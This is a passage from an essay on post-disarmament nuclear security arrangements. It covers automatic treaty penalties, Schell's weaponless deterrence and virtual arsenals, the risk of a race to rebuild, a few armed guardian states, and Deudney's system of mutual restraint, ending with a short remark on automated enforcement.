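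One way to reduce delay is to make penalties automatic. Once inspectors confirmed a violation, no vote would be needed, and every state would have to stop investing in the violator or selling it arms. Perkovich and Acton doubt that powerful states would agree to this, partly because a government might fear false accusations or punishment for reacting to a real threat. Automatic penalties would also weaken the protection that consent gives, because members could no longer refuse to help with an unjust operation.

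An authority with enough drones and software of its own could have the same effect without any change in the rules. A plant that could produce a bomb in 90 days would no longer protect anyone from abuse if the authority could close it in 30, whatever the members thought.

### Weaponless deterrence

In 1984, Jonathan Schell proposed abolishing nuclear weapons but keeping the ability to rebuild them. His plan didn't require a powerful central authority, because he wanted to avoid founding a world government. He had reached the idea in a 1978 conversation with William Shawn of *The New Yorker*, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security*.

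*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) examines the idea in the most detail. Ford explains that Schell's treaty would let states keep regulated preparations for making nuclear arms, in an agreed state of readiness. If one state began to rearm, the others would too, and the first would gain nothing. In Schell's words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". The strategic balance in the American plan of 1946 worked in much the same way, except that an international authority would have owned the plants.

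Michael Mazarr proposed "virtual nuclear arsenals" in 1995. In his version, states would separate warheads from missiles and store the parts, so that they could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Acton (2016) notes in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* that such schemes appeal to the realist idea of self-help. A government could rebuild its own deterrent, so it would not need to trust the world to rescue it.

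In such a world a departing member would have less to fear from the centre, which would have no bombs either. But leaving would alarm the others more than it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because no state would have finished weapons to balance any that the departing state might build. Perkovich and Acton therefore consider a treaty with no withdrawal clause, like the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on chemical and biological weapons. They think states would more readily accept a treaty that allowed withdrawal under strict conditions. A state in breach could not withdraw, and any other state might first have to accept inspections as intrusive as those in Iraq in 2002. They suggest such a clause might even increase confidence in the ban.

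The scientist Solly Zuckerman doubted that this amounted to abolition. He complained in The New York Review of Books in 1984 that Schell's solution would leave the world living under nuclear deterrence. That is true, but Schell intended it, hoping to remove the danger of sudden destruction while keeping the caution that the weapons had produced.

### The race to rebuild

Schelling doubted in 2009 that this caution would survive a major war. He argued that whether a country "has the bomb" is really a question of how many weapons it could make by what date. He expected a race to rebuild. The first country to finish might use its bombs on the others' factories and laboratories, demand that they admit its inspectors, or attack their leaders and call for surrender, and any of these would count as self-defence.

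A difference in speed would make the race start earlier. Suppose one country can rebuild in 30 days and its rival in 45. Ford's argument in New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* implies that in a crisis the slower country has a reason to begin at least 15 days before it expects the faster one to. The faster country may then interpret this head start as the beginning of an attack.

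Waltz thought the race would begin even before a crisis. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he predicted that any sensible nuclear power would respond to a ban by cheating, because the weapons are easy to hide and others might cheat too. He had argued in 1997 that only finished weapons can deter, because an aggressor might seize a city such as Hamburg before its victim could rearm, and then rely on the victim's reluctance to start a nuclear war to recover the city.

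Ford adds that a disassembled arsenal is easier to destroy than an assembled one. An enemy has to find and sink a missile submarine at sea, but can stop a country from rebuilding its arsenal by destroying any one essential site, such as the warhead store or the port. If rebuilding requires six sites and each has a 90 percent chance of surviving, the country can rebuild in only 53 percent of cases. Two independent copies of each site would raise this to 94 percent, at considerable expense. Inspectors would also have to know where the sites were, and that information would help an attacker.

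These objections have partial answers. Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that states would plan to launch weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford asks what justifies this confidence when the first state to rearm could strike a rival that is still unarmed. His question seems fair, because we can infer little from a government's peacetime plans about what it would do in a war it might lose. Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz propose burying and dispersing the facilities. This would make an attack harder, but the buried weapon parts would still have to be moved to a missile or an aircraft.

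Schell relied partly on missile defences. A state that cheated would have a small, untested secret force, and the other states could openly build large, well-tested defences against it. But if the cheating state also had good defences, it could stop the few missiles that the others managed to rebuild.

Perkovich and Acton thought a state with a few illegal bombs could not impose its will for long, because the others would bring superior conventional forces against it and rebuild their own weapons. They observed that nuclear weapons had deterred attacks on their owners but had not helped anyone seize and hold territory. Russia's war against Ukraine has weakened this argument, since Russia's nuclear arsenal has helped keep Western armies out while it occupies Ukrainian land. A short nuclear lead would also threaten some countries much more than others. A few bombs could destroy Israel, while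 the United States would probably survive them.

Schell replied to the study in *The Power of Abolition*, an essay published with it. He pointed out that the study had left out violations by a great power. If Russia broke the ban, he wrote, other countries could stop it only by returning to nuclear arms. He still wanted governments to commit to abolition first and solve the problems on the way, because a united world could put enormous pressure on anyone who held out. That pressure might well make it easier to reach zero. But the dangerous race would begin once a great power no longer shared the commitment, and by then the unity he counted on would be gone.

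A secret lead would upset weaponless deterrence most easily. Russia's stock of bomb material is uncertain by perhaps 4 percent, enough for around 4,000 warheads, according to a note in Perkovich and Acton's study. Even an honest Russian government could hardly prove that it had hidden nothing. China made the core of its first bomb in a day, so a state that had prepared every other part in advance might need only days or hours to turn hidden material into a weapon. Other states might then have no time to rebuild their own weapons, whatever the treaty's rules on readiness.

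Perkovich and Acton see virtual arsenals mainly as a possible stage on the way to full abolition. Only experienced workers have much of the skill needed to make a bomb, and if they retire without training successors, later generations will have to reinvent some of it. That would lengthen everyone's breakout time and make a race less sudden. But it would also gradually remove the protection that a nervous member kept its reserve to provide.

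Ford wants critics to compare weaponless deterrence with the real alternatives rather than perfect peace. He suggests it may be the "least worst" policy for former nuclear powers, because the ability to make weapons is spreading anyway. This is a reasonable defence of keeping some means to rebuild, but it is hardly evidence that the resulting balance would be stable.

### A few armed guardians

A few states could instead keep nuclear weapons while everyone else gives up even the means of making them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes fairly close to this, though it lets other members keep enrichment plants. The British defence expert Michael Quinlan preferred a few states with modest arsenals to a world with only virtual ones, because if some states already have finished weapons, nobody can win a race to build them first.

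The guardians could also hand their weapons to a common body. Perkovich and Acton describe such a plan, which the American analyst Roger Speed proposed in 1994. At first the nuclear powers would keep small arsenals but could use them only with the approval of the Security Council, where the permanent members would still have vetoes. Later they would give the weapons to an international force and surrender their vetoes over its use. The force would deter a state that had hidden or built a bomb, and might retaliate against it.

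Some countries would fear that such a force might use its bombs, and others would fear that it never would. India, Pakistan and Israel, which Speed left out, would probably demand an equal say. Perkovich and Acton conclude that states that trusted each other enough to create the force would already have solved most of the problems that made them want nuclear weapons.

Having several guardians reduces the danger of tyranny but increases the danger of misuse. Suppose there are five, and any three could together dominate the world. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of becoming willing to do so within a decade, the chance that at least three become willing is a little under 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single guardian. But if each of the five also has an independent 10 percent chance of misusing its weapons in that decade, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent.

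The 1 percent figure assumes that the guardians decide independently, and they might not. Two great powers could agree to ignore what each did to its weaker neighbours. Three could decide that all disarmed states should pay for their protection. A coalition of guardians is therefore the main threat to this arrangement. A disarmed member would be safe only as long as at least one powerful guardian would oppose the others on its behalf, perhaps at the risk of nuclear war.

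Waltz's essay in The National Interest explains why states without a friendly guardian would refuse to forgo nuclear weapons. He thought only nuclear weapons could prevent the United States from imposing its will on other countries. Governments that share this fear will want their own, and the guardians will have to keep stopping them.

### Mutual restraint

Daniel Deudney proposes a different kind of middle ground in *Bounding Power*. He argues that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nothing restrains their neighbours, and under hierarchy, where nothing restrains their ruler. The size of the union they need depends on how easily they can harm one another. When armies travelled on foot, a city or a kingdom could often protect its people, but no state can do so against missiles that cross an ocean in half an hour.

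His remedy is a system of mutual restraints, which he calls "negarchy" and finds in the early American union. These restraints include arms control. He also wants restraints within governments, because nuclear weapons let one leader make a decision that could kill millions before any parliament meets.

A global authority built on this principle might have inspectors everywhere but few troops of its own. Members would supply most of the force needed for enforcement and keep territorial armies that could defend their land but not invade a neighbour. Neither the centre nor any member would have a finished weapon of mass destruction. An aggressive member would face the combined strength of the others, and a centre that abused its power would have too few troops to act if members withheld theirs.

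This arrangement has advantages over the alternatives because its members need not be equally fast at rebuilding weapons or trust a few guardians to stay honest. A small, well-disguised biological laboratory would still defeat it, as it would almost any agreement. Mutual restraint can also protect injustice inside a member, as it protected slavery in the American South. Letting a large majority of members override this protection would allow them to stop a massacre, but the same majority could also act against an unpopular member that had done nothing wrong.

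The members would also have to preserve the balance as conditions changed. American governors lost control of their militias over more than a century, mostly through lawful steps that brought them federal money. A global centre might offer to pay for a small emergency force, then a larger one. Its members would save money each time, but by the time they wanted to refuse an order, the centre might no longer need their troops.

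Automation could shorten this process. An abusive ruler has so far needed thousands of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to obey. If machines could inspect, blockade and fight, the centre could enforce its orders without these people's consent. Members could insist that such machines work only while several governments keep renewing their authorisation. Members would need to build in this restriction before handing over the machines, because they might be unable to enforce it afterwards.
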